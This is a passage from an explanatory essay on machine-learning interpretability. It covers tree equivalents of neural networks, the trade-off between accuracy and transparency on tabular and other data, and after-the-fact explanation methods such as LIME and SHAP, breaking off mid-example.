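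For a network with one hidden layer, M units and d inputs, *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives the maximum as

C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, d)

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from M. With M fixed at 30, the maximum grows quickly as inputs are added:

| Inputs | Maximum number of regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 466 |
| 5 | 174,437 |
| 10 | 53,009,102 |
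| 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

In a very small network with 30 units and 30 inputs, all 2³⁰ on-off patterns of the units can occur, and each has its own formula.

Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units would give a tree at least 2⁶⁴ branches, far too many to handle, but expects that many could be removed. By the same formula, at most 2,081 of the 2⁶⁴ patterns can occur if the network has two inputs, but all of them can if it has 64 or more. Even for one hidden layer, the maximum number of regions is much easier to calculate than the actual number for a given network. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting a network's regions is #P-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as networks grow.

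Building the tree can be practical when there are few inputs. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, wrote a program that creates only the branches some input can reach. They applied it to networks that control two simulations, an underpowered car climbing a hill and a cart keeping a pole upright. Each conversion took less than a minute. It made software checks of whether the controller would reach its goal up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the cart.

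The car's network had two inputs and the cart's had four. Chang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of inputs and layers, the size of the tree grows no faster than a power of the width of the widest hidden layer. But the exponent increases with the number of inputs and layers, so the guarantee is of little use for a network that takes a whole medical record as input.

Villani and McBurney call the equivalent tree a white-box model, and say that computing it lets people fully understand the network's overall behaviour. This is true of the example network, but hard to accept for a tree with a billion leaves. They acknowledge that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. The tests are also harder to interpret than those in an ordinary tree. Even in the example, "x1 + 5 × x2 is above 7" is less familiar than "the pulse is above 90", and with forty inputs a test could involve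 all forty. The tree gives exactly the same results as the network, but for most networks it is also too complex for anyone to follow.

### Tests that are not reasons

Even a small tree's path can include a measurement that made no difference to the result. Patient 7 had a temperature of 40.0 °C and a pulse of 90, so the path reads: temperature above 38.0 °C, pulse not above 90, no flag. A doctor reading this might think the fever was part of the reason. But the tree never flags a patient with a pulse of 90 or less, whatever the temperature. The pulse is therefore a sufficient reason, meaning that it settles the result on its own.

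Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a path can be arbitrarily longer than a sufficient reason for the same result. Suppose an alarm should sound if a patient has at least one of ten signs. Whatever the order of the tests, the tree must have a path on which the first nine signs tested are absent and the tenth is present. That path contains ten tests, but the tenth sign alone is enough to explain the alarm. With a hundred signs, the path would contain a hundred tests, and one sign would still be enough.

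They also looked for redundant paths in trees learned from real data. One program they used was designed to produce interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to six levels. For the 30 datasets they report, 27 of its trees had at least one redundant path. The share of redundant paths in a tree ranged from 0% to 86%. On those paths, the average share of unnecessary inputs ranged from 17% to 45%, depending on the dataset.

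Even in published trees from algorithms that search for the best small tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One path tested five inputs when two were enough.

Izza and colleagues conclude that if a model is interpretable only when its explanations are short, decision trees should not count as interpretable. This seems too strong a conclusion about transparency, because the path is still a correct record of the steps, and their own method can remove the unnecessary tests almost instantly. But tracing a result also involves seeing why the steps led to it, and the path does not always show this. A hospital that shows doctors the path behind each flag should remove the unnecessary tests first, or doctors may treat irrelevant measurements as reasons.

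### Questions that are harder to answer for networks

Sufficient reasons also let us compare models without relying on anyone's impression of how readable they are. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked how hard it is for a computer to answer various questions about a model's result. They compared ReLU networks with linear models and with a family of models that includes decision trees, all with yes-or-no inputs.

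In the table, "easy" means that some method's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no such method exists unless some widely held but unproved assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, are false.

| Question about a patient's result | Trees and similar models | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few measurements would have to change to alter the result? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
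| Are these particular measurements a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| How many of the possible patients who share these measurements would get a flag? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Trees did better than networks on every question, which supports the usual view. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found the same pattern for another question: how much about a case could change without altering the result. For example, a doctor might want to know that a patient would still have been flagged even if several measurements had been normal.

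Neither trees nor linear models are easier to interpret overall, since each makes one question easy to answer that is hard for the other. This fits Räz's finding that people understand the two kinds of model in different ways. The third question also shows that not every explanation is easy to find in a tree. Izza and colleagues can quickly remove unnecessary tests until none of those remaining can go, but removing different tests might have left a shorter reason.

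These results are about worst cases, and a particular network may be much easier to analyse. They also measure difficulty for a computer rather than a person. A computer can easily analyse a tree with a million leaves that a doctor could not hope to follow. Barceló and colleagues claim only that their definition of interpretability matches some common beliefs about it, not that it is the right one. The results matter most to whoever has the complete model. If a supplier provides a tree, the hospital can reasonably expect an exact answer when a doctor asks for the smallest change that would have removed a flag. For a large network, the supplier may only be able to offer an approximation.

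### Many trees at once

Model builders often combine many decision trees. In a random forest, the computer grows each tree from a different sample of the data, then averages the trees' results or takes a majority vote. If a forest has 500 trees and each is ten levels deep, one patient's result can depend on 5,000 tests. A doctor could follow the patient's path through any one tree, but the final result combines all 500.

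Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extended the comparison to combinations of models. Checking whether some measurements are a sufficient reason for a result is easy for one tree and hard for a forest, even if every tree in the forest is tiny. But if the number of trees is small and fixed, several kinds of explanation become easy to compute. By contrast, combining just two linear models makes these questions hard.

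Merging the forest into one tree does not always solve the problem either. *Comparison of Random Forests, BDD, and Neural Networks* proves that some forests need enormously more tests when rebuilt with fewer trees.

For example, suppose a forest has 21 trees, each of which checks for a different sign of illness, and it flags a patient when at least 11 trees vote to do so. A single tree that gives the same results needs 705,432 leaves, because it needs a separate leaf for each sequence of yes and no answers that can decide the vote. But a nurse could learn in a few seconds to count the signs and flag any patient with 11 or more.

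So the size of the equivalent tree is not a reliable measure of how hard a model is for people to understand. A network with a single unit could count the 21 signs and would be just as easy to understand as the nurse's rule. A typical network is hard to understand because nobody has a comparably short description of what it does.

### Networks with readable parts

A neural network's units often mean nothing to people. One response is to build networks whose units people can interpret, such as the concept bottleneck models mentioned earlier. Another approach is to start from a decision tree.

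*Editable XAI* (2026) describes a method that converts a decision tree written by a user into an exactly equivalent network, whose units correspond to the parts of the tree. In a simplified version for the hospital's tree, a is 1 if the temperature is above 38.0 °C, b is 1 if the pulse is above 90, and each is 0 otherwise. A unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) gives 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. This unit represents "fever and fast pulse", and a doctor can read it as easily as the original tree.

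A builder can also use such a network as a starting point for training, but its units may then lose their meaning. Suppose training changes the constant in that unit from −1 to −0.4. The unit now gives 0.6 when only one of the two conditions holds, so it no longer means "fever and fast pulse", even if its label stays the same. Someone would have to check the labels again after training.

Other researchers train a network first and extract a tree afterwards. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) treats each of the network's decisions as a path linking particular inputs to a particular output, and builds the tree from these paths. The tree is meant to be equivalent to the network for a given set of decisions, so a doctor would need to know whether that set includes decisions about patients like hers.

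*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) introduces a type of network that always corresponds to a decision tree whose tests use weighted sums of the inputs and whose leaves each hold a fixed answer. The paper also shows that every such tree has an equivalent network of this type. The network is a compact way to store and train a tree, since M units can represent one with 2ᴹ leaves. But ten units are enough to produce a tree with 1,024 leaves, which brings back the problem of size.

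Orfanos and Lelis avoid that problem by keeping the network small. They train controllers using two networks, one that chooses actions and one that judges how good those actions are. The finished controller uses only the first, so they keep it small enough to convert into a short program of if-then rules and let the judging network be large. The resulting programs were at least competitive with those from other methods for learning readable controllers. This suggests that a model people need to read can still benefit from a large network during training, provided a small network can perform the task.

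## Whether transparent models predict less well

The pneumonia researchers gave up some predictive power to get a model they could read. Many people think transparent models always predict less well. Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) made the classic case that accuracy and simplicity conflict when the goal is prediction. Breiman, a statistician, gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

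Breiman's own results suggest that the accuracy lost by using a transparent model varies a great deal. On a set of printed letters, single trees misread 12.4% and forests 3.4%. On a set of patients who might have diabetes, single trees got 25.3% wrong and forests 24.2%. The single tree was the only transparent model in this comparison, and other transparent models can be more accurate.

Rudin calls the trade-off between transparency and accuracy a myth. She says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of meaningful measurements. She also thinks readable models can be more accurate, because analysts who can see what a model is doing notice and correct faults in the data.

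Breiman and Rudin disagree less than it seems, because people who talk about a trade-off may be making any of three claims:

- The best possible model for a task is opaque.
- The best model that anyone can learn from the available data is opaque.
- The best opaque model is better by enough to matter to the person using it.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two. A hospital choosing a model mainly needs to know about the third.

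### When a simpler model can tie or win

Let F be all the models a builder could use, and let T be those that a particular user could trace. Write L(f) for the loss of a model f, meaning its average error on new cases. Every model in T is also in F, so

min L(f) over F ≤ min L(f) over T.

The best transparent model therefore cannot predict better than the best model overall, but it can predict equally well. For example, if a patient's risk depends on a sum of points for age, pulse and blood pressure, no neural network can predict it better than a scorecard that adds up those points.

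Nobody gets to use the best possible model, though. Builders have to learn one from a limited number of records, and flexible models are more prone to overfitting. For a formula fitted by ordinary least squares, the standard estimate of its extra error, compared with the best possible model, is

b + σ²p/n

where b is the error that remains because the formula is too simple, σ² is the amount of random noise in the outcome, p is the number of parameters and n is the number of records.

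Suppose σ² is 1. A simple formula has 10 parameters and misses some real patterns, so its b is 0.1. A flexible formula has 200 parameters and can represent every real pattern, so its b is 0.

| Records | Extra error of the simple formula | Extra error of the flexible formula |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1,900 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 40,000 | 0.100 | 0.005 |

The simple formula predicts much better with 400 records, even though it describes the world incorrectly, but the flexible formula predicts much better with 40,000. So the first claim can be true of a task while the second is false.

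The estimate assumes that the builder takes no other precautions against overfitting. In practice, builders limit how large the parameters can get, or start from a model already trained on other data. Either can let a large model do well with few records.

### Many models that are nearly as good

Breiman also noticed that very different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Choosing 5 inputs out of 30 for a linear formula gives 142,506 possible combinations, and many of them may have an error within 1% of the lowest. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best:

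R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

where f* is the best model in F.

In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. In one version of the argument, F is finite, a share r of its models are in the Rashomon set, and k of the models in F are simple. If the simple models are like a random draw from F, the chance that none of them is in the set is at most (1 − r)ᵏ. For example, if 1% of the models in F are in the set and 500 are simple, the chance that the set contains no simple model is at most about 0.7%.

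The weak point is the assumption that the simple models are drawn at random. Simple models resemble one another, so on some tasks all 500 could fail for the same reason. For example, no short list of rules about individual pixels will distinguish cats from dogs.

Semenova and colleagues also give a version that needs no random draw. It assumes that every model in F has a simple model close to it, and that models close to each other have similar losses. If the Rashomon set extends far enough around some model, at least one simple model must fall inside it. This version is more realistic for smooth relationships, such as risk rising with age. But it assumes that simple models can approximate complicated ones, which is much of what the sceptics doubt.

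The Rashomon set usually can't be measured directly because F is too large. Semenova and colleagues estimated its size by sampling decision trees on dozens of datasets. Where the set seemed large, quite different learning methods tended to reach similar accuracy. This suggests that if a linear model, a forest and a boosted model perform about the same, it is worth looking for a simpler model.

A later paper, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), argues that when data are noisier, the Rashomon set makes up a larger share of the model class F. For example, whether someone repays a loan depends on many things that no record contains, such as whether they will lose their job next year. No model can predict repayment very well, so many models do about equally well.

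A simple model may exist and still take a long time to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested a program that searches for provably optimal small trees. The program took about a hundred times as long as the usual method of growing a tree, and its trees were smaller but slightly less accurate.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

Courts in several US states use COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its owner keeps the formula secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists*, wrote a program that finds the best short list of rules for a set of records. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts a new arrest within two years for

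- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin, who worked on the program, reports that the list and COMPAS make correct and incorrect predictions at similar rates, although the COMPAS questionnaire covers more than 130 factors.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested other simple models on records of 7,214 people from the same county.

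| Method | Inputs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Secret | 65.4% |
| Linear formula | 7 | 66.6% |
| Linear formula | 2 (age and number of earlier convictions) | 66.8% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary (opaque) | 7 | 65.2% |

About 45% of these people were arrested again, so predicting "no arrest" for everybody would have been correct about 55% of the time. None of the methods did much better, as one would expect if the outcome is very noisy.

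COMPAS is weaker evidence about the trade-off than it looks. Its owner replied to Dressel and Farid that the risk score uses only six inputs and that the rest of the questionnaire assesses people's needs. If so, COMPAS may be a fairly simple model that is opaque only because it is secret. Its results show that secrecy does not indicate predictive power. The support vector machine is a better test because it could represent patterns that the linear formula could not, yet it predicted no better.

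### Models that add up curves

Rule lists and linear formulas are very restrictive. An additive model, with its separate curve for each input, has more freedom. Its formula is

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Suppose a hospital's additive model starts from −3.0, and a patient gets 0.7 from the temperature curve and 1.2 from the pulse curve, for a total score of −1.1. For yes-or-no outcomes, the model turns a score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which here gives 25%. The doctor can see how much each measurement contributed and can use the pulse curve to see how the score would change at any other pulse.

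The explainable boosting machine is a widely used additive model. Training starts with a flat curve for each input, such as temperature or pulse. The algorithm grows a very small tree that uses only temperature to reduce the current error, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the temperature curve. It then does the same for each of the other inputs and repeats the cycle thousands of times.

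Each tree uses only one input, so all the trees that use temperature add up to a single temperature curve. A model built from thousands of trees can therefore fit on a few pages of graphs. In ordinary boosted trees, each tree can mix several inputs, so the total can't be drawn as one curve per input.

The program can also add terms for selected pairs of inputs, such as the combined effect of a high temperature and a slow pulse. But the model cannot represent a pattern that depends on three inputs at once. With two hundred inputs, even a list of separate contributions is a lot to read.

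Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common models, including opaque ones such as boosted trees. They trained models 68,500 times across 20 datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. Opaque models could still predict slightly better on average, because a trade-off can be common without holding in every case.

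*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is much larger, with 216 real datasets. It compares 12 distinct methods, but counts 16 because it lists four of them twice, once for numerical outcomes and once for yes-or-no outcomes. The methods include linear formulas, decision trees at most six levels deep, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data. The explainable boosting machine came first, with a clear lead on the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, where only symbolic regression came close, and a slight lead on the 79 with yes-or-no outcomes.

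The study included no boosted trees, random forests or large neural networks, so it cannot show whether transparent models predict less well than opaque ones. It is useful for choosing which transparent model to use in such a comparison. A comparison that uses a single tree or a linear formula, as Breiman's did, will usually exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent model.

### How large the gap is on tables of data

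Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model, both transparent and opaque, in *TabArena*, trying up to 200 settings for each. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and used only the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their other standards.

The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. The ratings don't take into account how much a model wins by, so a large Elo gap does not have to mean a large difference in error.

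They measure the size of the difference by improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's error, averaged over all the datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC.

| Model, with its best settings combined | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (a neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
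| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear models | 919 | 30.6% |

RealMLP should beat the explainable boosting machine on about five datasets for every one it loses. No model is best on every dataset, so even RealMLP has an improvability of 6.4%, and this is the fair baseline for the explainable boosting machine's 14.4%. The difference suggests that the explainable boosting machine predicts moderately worse than RealMLP. Linear models predict much worse.

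These figures may slightly overstate how well the explainable boosting machine predicts while remaining readable. The version in the table averages the predictions of several machines with different settings. When the outcome is yes or no, averaging the probabilities from several additive models does not produce an exactly additive model. The best single setting had an improvability of 15.0%, so the difference is small.

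The results behind these averages also vary widely between datasets. The table below gives some of them, with the best individual model of any kind in the last column.

| Task | Measure | Linear | Explainable boosting machine | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will have serious trouble repaying debts | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Who has diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Which airline customers are satisfied | AUC | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
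| Which drivers will accept a coupon | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |
| Health insurance costs | Typical error, dollars | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,499 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | Typical error, decibels | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |

On insurance costs, the explainable boosting machine was the best individual model. On debt and diabetes it came very close to the best, which fits the idea that many good models can exist when outcomes are noisy. The wing data come from wind-tunnel tests, where a few physical quantities interact with little noise. On these data, the best model's error was little more than half that of the explainable boosting machine. The coupon data do not fit this pattern, because people's choices are presumably noisy but the best model still had a large lead.

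The airline data show how improvability can mislead. The AUC rose by only 0.009, but the error fell by 64%, from 0.014 to 0.005. Whether this improvement matters depends on how the airline uses the predictions.

### The newest models

Since 2025, the leaderboard has been led by tabular foundation models, neural networks trained on a very large number of tables before being given the user's data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a 220-million-parameter model trained on artificial tables and released in September 2026. A version that does extra computation for each task ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, and the standard version ranks second.

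To use such a model, a hospital gives it the records of earlier patients and the new patient's measurements, and the model makes a prediction without further training. The result for one patient depends on 220 million weights and on every record in the hospital's table, so tracing it is even less realistic than with an ordinary neural network.

Foundation models for tabular data weaken the argument that simple models win when data are scarce. Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models were strongest on small datasets. An earlier version of TabPFN had the highest AUC on the diabetes data, which cover only 768 people. It could be flexible without overfitting because pretraining had already biased it toward the patterns that tables usually contain. A hospital with 400 records still has reason to avoid training a complicated model from scratch, but having little data no longer rules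 out every opaque model.

Prior Labs' results do not include the explainable boosting machine or linear models. An undated summary of the leaderboard, Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, ranks the explainable boosting machine 16th, with an Elo of 1272, and linear models 18th. Elo ratings change as new models join, so the 1272 cannot be compared directly with ratings from 2025 or September 2026.

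But we can roughly estimate the current gap from the improvability figures. From the 2025 results to those of September 2026, improvability rose from 6.4% to 14.3% for RealMLP and from 8.3% to 16.4% for LightGBM, because the best models had improved. If the explainable boosting machine's figure also rose by about eight points, it is now about 22%. The figure for the standard TabPFN-3.5 is 7.0%. If a transparent model has an AUC of 0.80, a model with 22% less error would have an AUC of about 0.84.

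The gap in accuracy between opaque and transparent models on tabular data has therefore widened since Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and transparency a myth. She is still right that the trade-off does not always hold, and on some datasets the gap is close to zero.

### Data from later years and other hospitals

TabArena tests models on a random sample of each dataset. But a hospital will use its model on next year's patients, and a supplier may have trained that model on data from other hospitals. Such cases are common. Of the 119 datasets that met all of Erickson and colleagues' other standards, 68 did not suit a random test.

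*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes these harder cases. Models meant to predict the future are tested on data from a later period than the training data, and models meant to work in new places are tested on groups, such as hospitals or countries, that were absent from the training data.

Using the wrong kind of test can change which model looks best. On two datasets that needed a test on new groups, the researchers tried a random test instead. The agreement between the two rankings of models was 0.49 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Between a fifth and a quarter of all pairs therefore swapped places.

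The foundation models in that study did well on datasets with up to 100,000 training records, but they fell behind on larger datasets and on new groups, where boosted trees and conventional neural networks, which are also opaque, did best. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap. According to Prior Labs, it matches the best other models on new groups and later data when there are at most 100,000 records, but conventional neural networks still lead when larger datasets are included.

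People sometimes expect transparent models to hold up better when conditions change, because they have less room to learn quirks of the training data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested transparent models by changing the proportion of positive cases in the test data, or by keeping a quarter of the range of outcomes out of the training data. When the outcomes were numbers, the explainable boosting machine, symbolic regression and another additive model still ranked highest, while single trees and formulas with many added terms dropped in the rankings. But the study included no opaque models, and *Beyond IID* included a linear model but no explainable boosting machine, so it is still unclear whether good additive models hold up better than opaque ones.

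### Images, language and proteins

The inputs so far, such as pulse or income, have each meant something on their own. In a photograph, each input is the brightness of one pixel, and the same pixel may show an ear in one picture and the sky in the next. A curve for that pixel would predict almost nothing and would not help a reader either. A model that recognises animals has to combine thousands of pixels into edges, shapes and objects, and deep neural networks learn these combinations from data.

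Brendel and Bethge tried to make part of the calculation readable in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019). Their network scores small patches of a photograph separately and adds up the scores, much as an additive model does. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five guesses out of 1,000 categories included the right answer 87.6% of the time. Comparable ordinary networks at the time reached over 92%.

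*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, 2019) describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a known species. The network was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was based on.

In both cases, a person can trace the last step, where the model adds up evidence, but a deep network still computes how much evidence a patch provides or how similar two birds' heads are. A partly readable network can therefore predict nearly as accurately as an opaque one, but it is not a transparent alternative in the way that an additive model is for tabular data.

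N-gram models of language are transparent, but they predict far less well than neural networks. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the same few words in a collection of text, so anyone can trace a prediction to the passages behind it. Researchers compare language models by perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. On a standard collection of a billion words, a five-word n-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz et al., 2016) reported 30.0 for a single neural network, and networks have improved enormously since then.

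*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) improved the old method by counting sequences of any length in five trillion units of text, a scale similar to the training data of large neural models. The resulting model correctly predicted the next unit of human-written text 47% of the time. This is impressive for counting, but such a model can only continue text in ways that appear in its data, so it cannot follow a new instruction or work through a new problem.

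Protein structure is the clearest scientific example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which biologists want to predict from the sequence. Every two years, a competition called CASP tests predictions against structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 competition, the neural network AlphaFold 2 had a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across, so AlphaFold 2's typical error was less than the width of an atom.

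The next best method also relied on neural networks, so the gap between AlphaFold 2 and a transparent method was larger still. When the structure of a closely related protein is known, a biologist can use it as a template and follow every step. Without a good template, the obvious alternative is to simulate the physics. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues, 2011) reports simulations of 12 proteins on a specially built supercomputer, but these proteins had at most 80 amino acids, and many proteins have several hundred. The simulation would also be hard to trace, because even though a scientist knows the equations, simulating a thousandth of a second takes hundreds of billions of steps.

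All three claims about the trade-off are true in practice for predicting new protein structures. Biologists who refused to use an opaque model would have to do without most of the predictions. Biologists can use AlphaFold 2 responsibly because a laboratory can check an important structure by experiment.

### Weighing a gap against the value of tracing

A hospital cannot look up how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a transparent model. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether properties of a dataset predict which family of models will do best on it. The study examined hundreds of properties of the 51 TabArena datasets, such as size and how closely the inputs are related. None reliably predicted whether neural networks or trees would do better, or whether a foundation model would beat the others. The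 study did not compare transparent models with opaque ones, and 51 datasets may be too few to reveal a pattern, but its results give the hospital no reason to expect that the properties of its data would predict the loss in accuracy.

The hospital therefore has to measure the gap on its own patients. It should compare the opaque model with both a single tree and a good additive model, using records from a later year than the training data, and repeat the test on different groups of patients. On the diabetes data, the best model led the explainable boosting machine by 0.004 in AUC, while the AUC of either varied by about 0.02 between tests. If neither model is consistently ahead on the same test patients, the hospital loses nothing it can detect by choosing the one its staff can trace.

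When there is a consistent gap, the hospital should express it as a number of patients. Suppose 500 patients deteriorate each year. Each model raises 1,000 alarms, but the opaque one catches 400 of the 500 and the transparent one catches 390, so a hospital using the transparent model would miss ten more of these patients a year.

On the other side are hidden faults like the asthma rule. Let q be the chance that the opaque model has a serious fault that testing would miss, but that staff would find and correct in a transparent model. Let d be the number of patients a year whom the fault would harm, and g the number whom the opaque model's better predictions would help. If these harms and benefits are equally serious, the transparent model is the better choice when

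q × d > g.

If the fault would cause the hospital to miss 40 patients a year and g is 10, the transparent model is better when q is above 25%. If g were 2, the break-even value of q would be 5%. If g were 50, the transparent model would not be better on these grounds at any value of q.

Nobody knows q exactly, but the hospital can often tell whether it is high or low. It is higher when the records reflect earlier treatment decisions, as the pneumonia records did, and lower when a randomised trial has already tested the model on similar patients. It is also low if nobody will study the transparent model's curves, because an unnoticed fault harms just as many patients even if people could have found it.

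The hospital can also try to shrink the gap before accepting it. Its statisticians can look at the patients for whom the opaque model was right and the additive model was wrong. If, for example, most of them had blood pressure that fell over several hours, the additive model may only need one more input, the change in blood pressure since the last reading.

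## Explanations computed after an opaque model has answered

A hospital that chooses an opaque model for its better predictions can still ask for reasons. The supplier might add a program that shows, beside the 32%, how much each measurement contributed. The program typically runs the model many more times on altered versions of the patient's record and summarises how the results change, but it has no part in producing the 32% itself. Researchers call this a post hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation.

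An explanation computed after a model has answered helps a doctor trace the result only if it reflects the steps the model took. It might instead accurately summarize how the model's results vary, which could be useful without being a trace. Or it might be a plausible story that fits the result. She can't tell which by looking at the explanation, so she has to know how the method that produced it works and how it has done in tests.

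### A simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works with any model, because it only needs to see the model's results. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, the program deletes words at random. For a photograph, it greys out patches.
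2. Run every copy through the model and record the results.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, with only a handful of inputs, to the model's results on these copies.

In symbols, the program looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the copies z, f(z) is the model's result for a copy and π(z) is the copy's weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

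The small neural network flagged a patient with a temperature of 40.0 °C and a pulse of 100, giving a score of 0.5. This case shows how much LIME can recover if the hospital cannot see inside the network and uses a version that varies the two measurements slightly.

| Temperature (°C) | Pulse | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40.0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 40.2 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 40.0 | 104 | 1.0 |
| 39.8 | 96 | −0.1 |

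All four rows fit a formula in which each degree adds 0.5 and each heartbeat per minute adds 0.125, which is exactly how the network behaves near this patient. But at the same temperature and a pulse above 140, each degree adds 1.5. If some of LIME's copies had pulses that high, the fitted figure for each degree could fall between 0.5 and 1.5 and be wrong in both places. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the network's two hidden units, and any other model with the same behavior near this patient would get the same explanation.

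LIME describes how a model behaves around one case without tracing its steps, but that can be enough to find a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

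Another of their tests is closer to the pneumonia case. A model that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the posts' headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Its accuracy fell to 57.3% on newly collected websites. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words, they trained a second model, which did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). Choosing by held-out accuracy would have favored the worse model, but machine learning non-experts recruited online were good at picking the better one from the explanations.

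These results are evidence that after-the-fact explanations can expose errors that test accuracy does not reveal. But the faults were easy to recognise once LIME highlighted them, since anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that a simple formula may fit the model badly even close to the case being explained, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. A hospital buying such a program should ask for that measurement.

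### Dividing a result among the inputs

Economists use Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to divide a team's winnings among the players who earned them together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the idea to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In their method, SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's result and the average result.

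Let v(S) be the model's result when only the inputs in the set S are known. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is what input i adds once the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is a weight. If one revealed the inputs in a random order, it would be the chance that exactly the inputs in S came before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount that an input adds, over all possible orders.

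Suppose two models estimate a risk from two factors: A, a fever, and B, low blood pressure.

| Factors present | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

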